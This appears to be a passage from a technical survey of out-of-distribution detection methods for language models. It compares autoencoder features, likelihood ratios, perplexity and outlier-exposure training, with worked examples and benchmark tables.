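5. From the reference set, estimate how likely feature j is to be in the top ten at one layer when feature i is in the top ten at the layer before.
6. Score a new text by the average of −log p(j | i) over all such pairs and layers.

The estimate in step 5 is p(j | i) = (C + α) / (N + αF). C is the number of reference texts containing the pair (i, j), N is the total count for all pairs that start with i, and F is the number of features. The constant α keeps the probability above zero for pairs that never occurred. With α = 1, F = 16,000 and N = 1,000, a pair seen in 90 reference texts adds a term of about 5.2 to the average, and an unseen pair adds 9.7.

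Transitions between layers seem to carry extra information. In a simpler test, Shaheen and Mendelson only checked whether a text's features had occurred in the reference set. Checking one layer at a time gave an average AUROC of 0.845, and checking pairs of features from neighbouring layers gave 0.916. Sequences over three layers gave 0.913, so adding a third layer didn't help.

The main baseline is a likelihood ratio, which compares a text's probability under the general model with its probability under a copy fine-tuned on ID text. The first two rows use 20 Newsgroups as ID, and the others are near-OOD tests on unseen classes or intents. The figures for AGNews, a news dataset, are averages over four splits.

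| OOD texts | Features, 2B model | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Features, 9B model | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.978 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| IMDB | 0.917 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| AGNews | 0.920 | 0.765 | 0.853 | 0.753 |
| ROSTD | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| CLINC150 | 0.739 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.849 |

The likelihood ratio does better on both far-OOD tests shown. AUROC understates the difference on IMDB. To catch 95% of the reviews, the 2B feature detector flagged 62.4% of ID posts, while the likelihood ratio flagged 0.7%. The feature detector is clearly better only on AGNews.

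The detector's worst result is on CLINC150 with the 2B model, where it flagged 83.3% of supported queries in order to catch 95% of those outside the supported intents. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the 150 intents making finer distinctions than the features do, so that different intents activate overlapping sets of features. With the 9B model, the gap in AUROC was narrower, and the detector flagged fewer supported queries than the likelihood ratio did (48.3% against 64.4%).

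Shaheen and Mendelson did not compare their detector with a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance in the same model. When they replaced the features with the 32 strongest entries of the raw hidden states and used a different transition model, the average AUROC on AGNews fell from 0.912 to 0.753. This supports using features when the detector records only which entries are strongest, but a Mahalanobis detector uses the actual values, so the result doesn't show that features would outperform one. On CLINC150, Barkley and colleagues did better (0.903) with a plain Mahalanobis distance in a different frozen decoder, also without labels, so there is no sign that Shaheen and Mendelson's more complex method helps on that dataset.

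The method also requires a trained autoencoder for every layer it uses. On all 26 layers of the 2B model, the autoencoders would add almost a billion multiplications per token, roughly half as many as the model already performs. But the builder avoids fine-tuning and gets features with readable labels.

Those labels offer some insight into errors. When business news was ID, the technology articles that looked most familiar were often about earnings, such as a report on Intel's profits, so the errors were partly due to the dataset's categories. The explanations for individual scores are weaker. Shaheen and Mendelson list the transitions that added most to a text's anomaly score. These are the text's least typical transitions, so they can't show why the total was low. For an article about Microsoft messaging software, one listed transition led to a feature for "electron interactions and superconductivity".

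### Reconstruction error and rare features

An autoencoder trained on familiar hidden states may reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly or need unusual features to do so. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine both signs in one score for each token:

F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ_i z_i log[(1 − p_i) / p_i]

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and p_i is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active on 1% of those examples has its strength multiplied by 4.6, while one active on half of them adds nothing to the score. Suresh and colleagues call this an energy score, but it is unrelated to the energy computed from a classifier's logits.

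They tested it on a small GPT-2 model trained only on simple stories without typing errors, which makes it unusually clear what the model has not seen. They then added typing errors to some of the words. When every word contained an error, the model's sixth layer activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text. The AUROCs for separating clean stories from altered ones were:

| Score | Errors in 20% of words | Errors in 80% of words |
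|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Autoencoder energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |

In this direct comparison, the autoencoder score outperforms a plain distance by a moderate margin. It needs only one autoencoder, and the choice of layer seems to matter little. When Suresh and colleagues classified stories as clean or altered using each of the eight layers in turn, Cohen's kappa was at least 0.87 for every pair of layers (1 means perfect agreement).

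The score also rose on unfamiliar styles of writing, averaging 528 for the training stories, 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare. In Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model trained on far more varied data, errors in 80% of words raised the average from 772 to 859, but the scores of clean and altered stories overlapped more than in the small model.

Typing errors and changes of style are background shifts, so these results are little evidence of how well unsupported intents can be detected. Typing errors can still be worth flagging because they may harm accuracy. In another test in the study, errors in 5% of the words in multiple-choice exam questions lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%.

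## Comparing a text's likelihood under two language models

A decoder assigns a probability to every text, so a simple detector can be made by fine-tuning the decoder on the reference set and flagging any text with a low probability. This requires only the probability of each token, not labels or hidden states. But the method is unreliable on its own. On some datasets, for almost every pair of one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution text, it gives the out-of-distribution text the higher probability.

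### Length and fluency

The log-likelihood of a text x with T tokens is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A text's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never positive, so longer texts tend to get lower totals. If each token has a probability of about 0.05, a 10-token text has a log-likelihood of about −30 and a 200-token text has one of about −600. A bank that flagged messages with low log-likelihoods would therefore mostly flag long ones.

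The usual correction for length is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, T. Perplexity does this and is defined as exp(−log p(x) / T). A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text as well as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of dividing by length on four datasets of short texts in *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*. The correlation between likelihood and length was between −0.57 and −0.83 before dividing and between −0.10 and 0.04 afterwards.

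Perplexity fails to flag out-of-distribution text that is easy to predict. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) reports that a summarisation model trained on XSUM had lower perplexity on CNN and *Daily Mail* data than on XSUM itself. In *The Geometric Blind Spot of Perplexity*, Tabares Montilla (2026) used mathematical problems as in-distribution data and found that program code had lower perplexity than the problems under Llama 3 8B (2.57 against 2.76). The AUROC for detecting code was 0.352 with that model and 0.150 with Mistral 7B, both worse than chance.

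Part of the problem is that a general model's perplexity depends on what was common in pretraining. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the perplexity of statements under OLMo, whose training data is public, correlated strongly with how often their word sequences occurred in that data. Lasagne recipes are common on the web, so one may have low perplexity even though the bank's assistant doesn't cover cooking. Perplexity is more suitable when the reference set is the pretraining data itself, as in Hofmann and colleagues' test on Pythia, where it beat Mahalanobis distance.

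### The likelihood paradox

The same failure occurs with images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and unseen CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46, where a lower value means a more probable image. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

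Even a perfect model of the ID data can assign higher likelihoods to OOD data than to ID data, which is called a paradox. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives an example in which each data point is a single number. Suppose ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD data follow a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation 0.1. The OOD values lie close to 0, where the ID density is highest, so their average log-density under the ID model is −0.92, compared with −1.42 for ID values.

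Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, describe the general case. For texts from a source Q, the average log-likelihood under a model P is

−KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q)

KL(Q ‖ P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits the source, which is what a detector needs. H(Q), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the source is, regardless of the model. Suppose the bank's model fits customers' messages perfectly and their entropy is 3 per token, so their average log-likelihood is −3. The model might fit automated delivery notices badly, with a divergence of 1.5, but their entropy might be only 0.5. Their average log-likelihood is then −(1.5 + 0.5) = −2, so they look more familiar than customers' messages.

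Entropy may not be the whole explanation. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that if ID and OOD data never overlapped, a perfect model would give OOD data a likelihood of zero and the divergence would be infinite. Imperfect models therefore probably contribute too.

One response is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose such a test, which compares the likelihoods of new inputs with those of ID data. It detected the OOD images in several of the earlier failures. But it can't detect a foreign source whose divergence and entropy add up to the usual total, such as notices with a divergence of 1.5 and an entropy of 1.5 in the bank example.

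### Deriving the likelihood ratio

A better score follows from treating detection as a choice between two explanations: the text came from the ID source, with distribution p_in, or from an OOD source, with distribution p_out. Adding a text x to the set that the detector flags raises the false alarm rate by p_in(x) and the catch rate by p_out(x). To catch as much as possible for a given false alarm rate, the detector should therefore flag the texts with the highest ratio first:

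R(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

The likelihood ratio R is a text's likelihood under the OOD distribution divided by its likelihood under the ID distribution. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other score has a higher catch rate at any false alarm rate, so none has a higher AUROC. If a share α of incoming texts is OOD, a text with ratio R is OOD with probability αR / (αR + 1 − α). With α = 0.1, a text needs a ratio of 9 to be as likely OOD as ID.

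A model fine-tuned on the reference set can estimate p_in. The difficulty is p_out, because the builder doesn't know what else will arrive. The likelihood ratio method uses the general model from before fine-tuning, called the base model, in its place:

s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

This assumes that OOD text follows the base model's distribution. The lemma guarantees the best ranking only if that is true, but real OOD messages to a bank are not a random sample of everything people write. Still, the assumption is more realistic than the one behind plain likelihood. Zhang and Wischik show that ranking by p_in alone amounts to setting p_out to a constant, which treats a recipe and a random string of characters as equally likely OOD texts.

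The ratio also cancels the entropy term. For texts from a source Q, the average score is KL(Q ‖ fine-tuned) − KL(Q ‖ base), which is positive when the base model fits the source better. If the delivery notices had a divergence of 0.5 from the base model, they would average +1 per token. Customers' messages would average below zero because the fine-tuned model fits them better.

### A worked example

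The following invented log-likelihoods show how the scores differ:

| | ID text | OOD text | Fluent OOD text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Log-likelihood, base model | −600 | −40 | −20 |
| Log-likelihood, fine-tuned model | −560 | −42 | −21 |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned model | 16.4 | 66.7 | 8.2 |
| Log ratio, s(x) | −40 | +2 | +1 |

Under either model, the ID text has by far the lowest likelihood, so a detector based on likelihood would flag it before the other two. Perplexity ranks the ordinary OOD text correctly but not the fluent one. The likelihood ratio ranks both correctly, because fine-tuning made the ID text more probable and the OOD texts slightly less probable.

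Short messages are still harder to classify because the ratio provides less evidence for them. The ID text gains 0.2 per token from fine-tuning, so a ten-token ID text with the same gain per token would score −2, much closer to the OOD texts.

### Earlier versions with smaller models

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed a version of the ratio to recognise DNA from unfamiliar bacteria. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626, partly because it depended heavily on the proportion of two of the four DNA bases. They divided this likelihood by the likelihood under a background model trained on randomly mutated copies of the ID sequences. The mutations destroy the patterns specific to known bacteria but leave the base proportions largely intact, so the ratio cancels the effect of those proportions.

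Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to text in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. They trained two LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, one on customer requests and the other on copies with about half the words replaced at random. On SNIPS, the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.817 to as much as 0.940. On ROSTD, one way of choosing replacement words raised it from 0.954 to 0.964, but the other two lowered it.

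Jin and colleagues suspected that a background model trained on scrambled text learns little except length. In their tests, its likelihood correlated with text length, with coefficients between −0.79 and −0.95. Dividing the ID model's likelihood by length gave a higher AUROC than the ratio of the two models' likelihoods on two of four datasets, and nearly the same AUROC on the other two.

They therefore used a pretrained GPT-2 as the background model and a fine-tuned copy as the ID model. They also built a distance-based detector by training a small encoder to group unlabelled ID texts into clusters. The AUROCs were:

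| Dataset | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Likelihood ratio, GPT-2 | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| SNIPS | 0.937 | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Stack Overflow question titles | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.837 |
| Web search snippets | 0.824 | 0.803 | 0.947 |

The likelihood ratio improved on perplexity by at most 0.02 and did worse than perplexity on search snippets. Clustering was better on every dataset. Dividing both likelihoods by the text's length before taking the ratio helped on two datasets and hurt on two.

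### Far-OOD and near-OOD results with larger models

In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues revisited this ratio with Llama 2 and Mistral, decoders with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Switching those matrices off gives the base likelihood, so only one copy of the model has to be kept in memory. Each text still needs two passes.

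The far-OOD tests used 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution (ID) dataset. With Llama 7B, the likelihood ratio's AUROC was 1.000 on all the OOD datasets, while plain likelihood scored 0.008 on SST-2, 0.063 on RTE and 0.755 on IMDB. Plain likelihood reversed the rankings on SST-2 and RTE largely because the benchmark's OOD texts are short. The ratio's perfect scores are hardly better than those of a frozen RoBERTa.

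The near-OOD tests are more informative. The table compares Llama 7B with a Mahalanobis detector that uses intent labels, following Podolskiy and colleagues' method:

| Dataset | Plain likelihood, no labels | Likelihood ratio, no labels | Mahalanobis, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The likelihood ratio beat plain likelihood on all three datasets, and beat Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' reruns of the two earlier text methods. On SNIPS it also beat the detector that uses labels, but that result comes from only one pair of held-out intents, and results on SNIPS vary between splits. A larger model did not help on CLINC150, where Llama 13B scored 0.915.

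Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap on CLINC150 to its 150 intents, which give a detector that uses labels much more information than the handful in SNIPS. The ratio measures whether a message resembles the reference set as a whole and doesn't use the boundaries between intents, so fine-tuning can also raise the likelihood of a near-OOD request. For example, training on the bank's messages makes "I'd like to open an account" more probable, even when the customer means a share-trading account.

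Later results suggest that 0.917 may be close to the highest score the ratio can reach on this dataset. The ratio scored lower with both Gemma 2 models that Shaheen and Mendelson tested, and Barkley and colleagues' distance in a frozen decoder came close to 0.917 without fine-tuning.

### Why plain likelihood can win on spam

Spam filtering is a harder test of the assumption about OOD text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B on legitimate messages only, then treated spam as OOD. For the last column, they also used spam to fine-tune the model that supplies p_out.

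| Dataset | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Ratio, with spam for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam emails | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| SMS text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

The ratio is far better on two of the email collections, but plain likelihood is better on text messages, with an FPR95 of 8.8% against 48.7% for the ratio. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues explain that SMS spam often contains deliberate misspellings to get past filters. The base model also assigns such text a low probability, so it poorly approximates the distribution of SMS spam.

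Suppose an ordinary text message has a log-likelihood of −70 under the base model and −60 under the fine-tuned one, and a misspelt advertisement of the same length has −130 and −121. The fine-tuned log-likelihoods differ by 61, which makes the advertisement easy to detect. But the log-likelihood ratios (base minus fine-tuned) are −10 and −9, because the subtraction cancels most of what makes the advertisement improbable under both models. Length may also help plain likelihood detect advertisements, since they are often longer than messages between friends and longer texts tend to have lower likelihoods.

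The results in the last column fit the derivation. Once the model in the numerator has been trained on examples of spam, it is a much better estimate of p_out, and the ratio works on all four datasets. Without such examples, a builder who expects garbled or deliberately altered text could use perplexity alongside the ratio, since the fine-tuned model already provides it.

The ratio can also fail on very short inputs. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues applied it to questions for specialised question-answering models, it often did worse than chance unless they also scored the generated answer.

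### Distances as a remedy for perplexity's blind spot

Tabares Montilla's alternative to perplexity, called intrinsic dimension, needs only one model. It measures how many dimensions the hidden states vary in. In the test with mathematical problems and code, this was about 34 for the mathematical problems and about 4 for the code. Intrinsic dimension and Mahalanobis distance each had an AUROC of 1.000 on all five OOD domains in both models.

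*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) gives a reason to look at dimension. Simple OOD data can lie in a region where a model's density is high but which is so thin that it contains almost no probability. The model would then almost never generate such data, despite their high likelihood.

The accompanying software package, *GeoOD*, fits a mean and covariance to the hidden states of reference texts, with a recommended minimum of 50 texts, and scores new texts by Mahalanobis distance. It reports intrinsic dimension only for batches, so it scores a single customer message by distance alone. Fifty texts are far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for Llama 3 8B's 4,096-dimensional hidden states, so a builder would need more texts or strong shrinkage. Code and mathematical problems are easy to tell apart, so the perfect scores give little indication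 of how the method would handle an unsupported banking request.

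## Training with collected and generated outliers

Most of the detectors so far learn only from ID text. In the spam tests, however, training one of the likelihood ratio's two models on spam improved detection on all four datasets. Outlier exposure applies the same idea to other detectors by training them on texts known or presumed to be OOD. Developers can collect these texts from existing datasets or generate them with a language model.

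### The outlier exposure loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to a classifier's usual training loss:

L = (average over ID texts of −log p_y) + λ × (average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k)

Here p_k is the probability the classifier gives to class k, y is the correct class, K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards confidence in the correct class on ID texts. The second is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the classifier's prediction, so it rewards equal probabilities for all classes on outliers. After training, the detector still uses 1 − MSP as its score.

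Suppose a bank's classifier has four intents and gives a lasagne request the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The second term is then

−¼ (log 0.97 + 3 log 0.01) = 3.46

The loss is lowest, at log 4 = 1.39, when the prediction is uniform. The gradient on each logit is proportional to p_k − 1/K, so training pushes the top logit down with a strength of 0.72 and each of the others up with a strength of 0.24. The gradient shrinks as the probabilities even out. A prediction of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 has a loss of 1.44, just above the minimum.

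### A "none of these" class and an energy margin

The builder can instead add a class for outliers, giving the classifier K + 1 outputs. Two natural outlier scores are then the probability of the extra class and one minus the highest probability among the known classes.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* derives what an ideal classifier would learn from each loss. If a text has probability q of being ID, outlier exposure teaches the classifier to give class y the probability

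q × p(y | x, ID) + (1 − q) / K

With four intents, consider a message that is 60% likely to be ID and has a clear intent, and another that is certainly ID but could equally well have either of two intents. The anomaly scores would be:

| Score | 60% likely ID, clear intent | Certainly ID, two possible intents |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, 1 − MSP | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "none of these" | 0.40 | 0 |
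| 1 − highest known-class probability | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Only the probability of the extra class separates unfamiliarity from ambiguity. The other two scores mix them. This is a drawback for ambiguous messages, but it makes the detector less dependent on the particular outliers in its training data.

The energy margin is a third option. Ordinary cross-entropy does not fix the overall size of a text's logits, so Liu and colleagues train the energy E directly:

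L_energy = average over ID texts of max(0, E − m_in)² + average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E)²

They add this energy penalty to the classification loss with a weight of 0.1. With an ID margin of m_in = −20 and an outlier margin of m_out = −5, an ID text with an energy of −17 incurs a penalty of 9, as does an outlier with an energy of −8. An ID text at −22 incurs none. The ID margin must be the lower of the two, but the paper prints the candidate values the wrong way round. Using them as printed would leave a range of energies in which neither ID texts nor outliers are penalized. *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (2021) applies the same loss to models that process source code.

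Liu and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. The classifiers then accepted 8.5% of OOD images with outlier exposure and 3.3% with the energy margin. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* used the same network, with photographs from OpenImages as the training outliers, and found smaller differences between the methods and a different ranking. The table gives the share of OOD images accepted, at the same 95% acceptance rate for ID images.

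| Training | CIFAR-10 as ID, average of seven OOD sets | CIFAR-100 as ID, house numbers as OOD | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP | 53.0% | 75.5% | 80.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 15.2% | 47.4% | 84.6% |
| Energy margin | 18.6% | 39.5% | 92.8% |
| Extra class, its own probability | 18.8% | 11.6% | 93.9% |
| Extra class, highest known-class probability | 16.5% | 37.1% | 84.5% |

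The choice of loss matters much less than whether the classifier trains on outliers at all. But every form of outlier training made CIFAR-10, which is near-OOD for CIFAR-100, harder to detect (last column).

### Collected outliers on text

The original text experiments used GRUs, a type of recurrent network. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on each of three datasets for five epochs, then fine-tuned it for two more using sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as outliers. They tested it on OOD texts from datasets they had not used for training or tuning.

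| ID dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | ID texts flagged when catching 90% of OOD, before | The same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.827 | 0.977 | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC, 50 types of question | 0.821 | 0.993 | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST, film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The exact source of the outliers hardly mattered. Replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg changed the average AUROC on film reviews from 0.893 to 0.901. Editing the outliers to look more like the ID texts did help. Hendrycks and colleagues found that without this step, a network could tell the two apart by a superficial cue and became a weaker detector. For example, if all the outliers began with a capital letter and no film review did, the network could achieve a low loss by checking only the first character.

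Training on outliers can also make a language model's likelihoods more useful for OOD detection. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a word-level model on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, then trained it to make uniform predictions on tokens from Wikipedia outliers. This raised the AUROC from 0.812 to 0.992. A character-level model improved less, from 0.775 to 0.863, and still flagged 89% of ID sequences at the threshold that caught 90% of OOD sequences.

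### Outliers made from ID text

If a bank has no suitable corpus of outliers, or if Wikipedia text may be too unlike its customers' messages, it can create outliers by altering those messages.

Sundararaman, Mehta and Carin (2022), in *Pseudo-OOD training for robust language models*, do this by hiding words. Their method, POORE, starts from a BERT classifier that has already learned the supported intents:

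1. Score each word by how much attention the last layer pays to it, with extra weight for words from texts that lie far from their class mean in Mahalanobis distance. The highest-scoring words become keywords.
2. Replace some of the other words in each message with a blank, chosen at random. The result is a pseudo-OOD text, which keeps the keywords but loses much of their context.
3. Fine-tune for one more epoch with three terms: the classification loss, a loss for predicting hidden keywords from their context, and minus the distance between each message's embedding and that of its altered copy.
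4. Score new texts by Mahalanobis distance.

The third term pushes the two embeddings apart. This should make the classifier rely less on single words such as "stolen", which could cause it to classify a message about a stolen bicycle as card fraud. But a message reduced to "stolen", "card" and blanks may still be a fraud report, so some of these outliers are labeled OOD when they are actually in-distribution.

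Sundararaman and colleagues tested POORE on three dialogue datasets:

| Dataset | AUROC, plain Mahalanobis | AUROC, POORE | FPR90, plain Mahalanobis | FPR90, POORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.769 | 0.811 | 65.3% | 48.3% |
| FLOW | 0.731 | 0.741 | 63.8% | 69.3% |
| ROSTD | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

POORE shows a clear gain only on STAR, and part of that gain does not come from its own additions. MASKER, an earlier method that also hides context, reached 0.794 on STAR when combined with Mahalanobis distance. Sundararaman and colleagues also chose the weight of the distance term separately for each dataset, and the value they chose for ROSTD, 0.00001, nearly removes the term.

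Another approach mixes embeddings instead of editing words. Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, draw one embedding from each of two different intents, h_α and h_β, and combine them:

h = θ h_β + (1 − θ) h_α, with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1

The classifier learns a "none of these" class from these mixtures and from questions in SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. The mixtures fall only in the gaps between intents, where near-OOD requests tend to land in a fine-tuned encoder. For example, if two intents are centred on (−5, 0) and (5, 0), their mixtures lie roughly on the line between them and give the classifier no information about a text at (0, 20), so the SQuAD questions are needed too. About one mixture in ten has θ below 0.05 or above 0.95, which makes it almost identical to a real message.

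DROID combines two frozen sentence encoders with a small classifier of about 1.6 million parameters, and trains on mixed and collected outliers. Rashwan and colleagues tested it on CLINC150, hiding some of the intents during training and adding the dataset's own out-of-scope queries to the test. With half of the intents known, DROID reached an F1 of 96.5 on the unknown class. The best of twelve other methods reached 90.1, and an earlier classifier that also trained on mixed and collected outliers reached 84.3.

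Much of that advantage comes from the encoders. On BANKING77, a dataset of 77 banking intents, DROID scored 92.9 with half of the intents known and one of its encoders adapted to CLINC150's unlabelled queries. The score fell to 78.8 when general RoBERTa embeddings replaced that encoder. Increasing the outliers of each kind from 100 to 500 added about 3 points, and the gains levelled off after a few hundred.

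### Prompting for new labels, then for examples

Altered messages contain little that is new. A language model can write a fluent request for a service the bank has never offered, and Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, use one to do so in two stages:

1. Give GPT-3 an instruction and the known labels, and let it continue the list. For a news dataset, the prompt asks for a diverse list of news genres and begins with world, sports, and science and technology. Repeating this five times gives a varied set of labels.
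2. Remove synonyms of the known labels with a thesaurus.
3. Pick a new label at random, show a smaller model, GPT-J, one real example of each known class, and ask for an example of the new label. Repeat until there are 100,000 examples.

The real examples keep the format and style of the generated texts close to the ID texts, while the new label changes the content. Xu and colleagues also deleted the true label of the held-out class whenever GPT-3 generated it, because the language models' pretraining data might have included the dataset's own examples of that class. In practice, someone building a detector would want to keep these correct labels.

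Some generated examples will inevitably belong to a known class, and outlier exposure would push the classifier towards a uniform prediction on those too. Xu and colleagues therefore use a gentler contrastive loss. For each pair of an outlier x′ and an ID text x, it adds

max(0, c(x′) − c(x))

where c is the MSP. An outlier with an MSP of 0.6 costs nothing next to an ID text with 0.9, though outlier exposure would keep pushing it down. An outlier with 0.95 costs 0.05.

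They trained BERT classifiers on four datasets with some classes held out. The classifiers sorted questions by type (TREC-10), news by topic (AGNews), tweets by emotion, and sentences by the relation between two entities in them (TACRED). The table gives the AUROC for detecting the held-out classes.

| Outliers and loss | TREC-10 | AGNews | Emotion | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 0.764 | 0.850 | 0.463 |
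| Wikipedia, outlier exposure | 0.850 | 0.783 | 0.888 | 0.462 |
| Generated, outlier exposure | 0.742 | 0.855 | 0.910 | 0.535 |
| Generated, contrastive loss | 0.908 | 0.826 | 0.934 | 0.509 |
| Generated from the true label, contrastive loss | 0.920 | 0.849 | 0.942 | 0.512 |
| Real texts of the held-out class, contrastive loss | 0.983 | 0.917 | 0.988 | 0.631 |
| Real texts of the held-out class, outlier exposure | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.890 |

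When combined with the contrastive loss, generated outliers work better than Wikipedia sentences on all four datasets, although the result on TACRED is still close to chance. These are all near-OOD tests, where Wikipedia sentences help much less than they did in detecting texts from other datasets.

The lower rows show that more of the remaining error comes from writing unrealistic examples than from guessing the wrong topics. Giving the generator the true label raised the AUROC by at most 0.023, but replacing its examples with real ones raised it by a further 0.046 to 0.119. A manual check supports this conclusion, since about 82% of the labels GPT-3 proposed for AGNews were new, but only 41% of the examples GPT-J wrote from them belonged to a new class.

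GPT-J is a weak model by current standards, and a modern one would follow the label more often. But even a generator with 125 million parameters improved on training without outliers, and 1,000 examples were enough to improve a combined measure of accuracy and detection on every dataset.

### Outliers from an instruction-tuned model

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger generator, Llama 3 70B Instruct, with a separate prompt for each kind of OOD text.

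Generating far-OOD text takes two stages. To imitate GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the first prompt requests ten varied questions on subjects from arithmetic to probability. The second prompt contains some of these questions and a request for five new ones with worked answers. Near-OOD text takes only one stage, because real ID texts can serve as the examples. For instance, a prompt for film reviews contains public comments with their labels and a request for reviews with matching sentiment.

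Abbas and colleagues then discard outputs that are invalid, repetitive, low-quality, too long or too short. They don't describe a check for outputs that are really ID. The detector is Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned with LoRA to label text as positive, negative or "neutral", which stands for OOD. Training uses about 6,000 examples, divided roughly equally between the three labels.

Eight of the nine dataset pairs concern harmful text. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labelled by toxicity. BeaverTails contains questions and answers labelled by type of harm, and Abbas and colleagues use the category for non-violent unethical behaviour as ID. They compare training on generated outliers with training on real ones from the OOD dataset itself, and with four scores from a classifier trained without outliers: MSP, energy, and two variants of energy called ReAct and DICE. The table gives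 the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID texts.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Best of the four scores | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | GSM8K (mathematics) | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Civil Comments | MBPP (Python problems) | 80.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Civil Comments | SST-2 (film reviews) | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen (statements about minorities) | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
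| BeaverTails | GSM8K | 24.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| BeaverTails | MBPP | 34.6% | 0% | 0% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

The ninth pair comes from reward modelling, in which a model scores an assistant's answers to guide its training. The reward model did well on chat but badly on reasoning, so a small classification layer was added to tell the two apart, with the rest of the model frozen. The layer was right 94.8% of the time when trained with generated outliers and 95.2% with real ones.

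Generated outliers did as well as real ones on far-OOD text. But these pairs are easy to separate, and none of the four baseline scores measures distance. A nearest-neighbour detector on a frozen encoder might also separate news comments from Python problems, without training on any outliers. The results on film reviews and ToxiGen are better evidence for the method. On the last two BeaverTails rows, the method still misclassifies most OOD texts as in-distribution, but fewer than the alternatives do.

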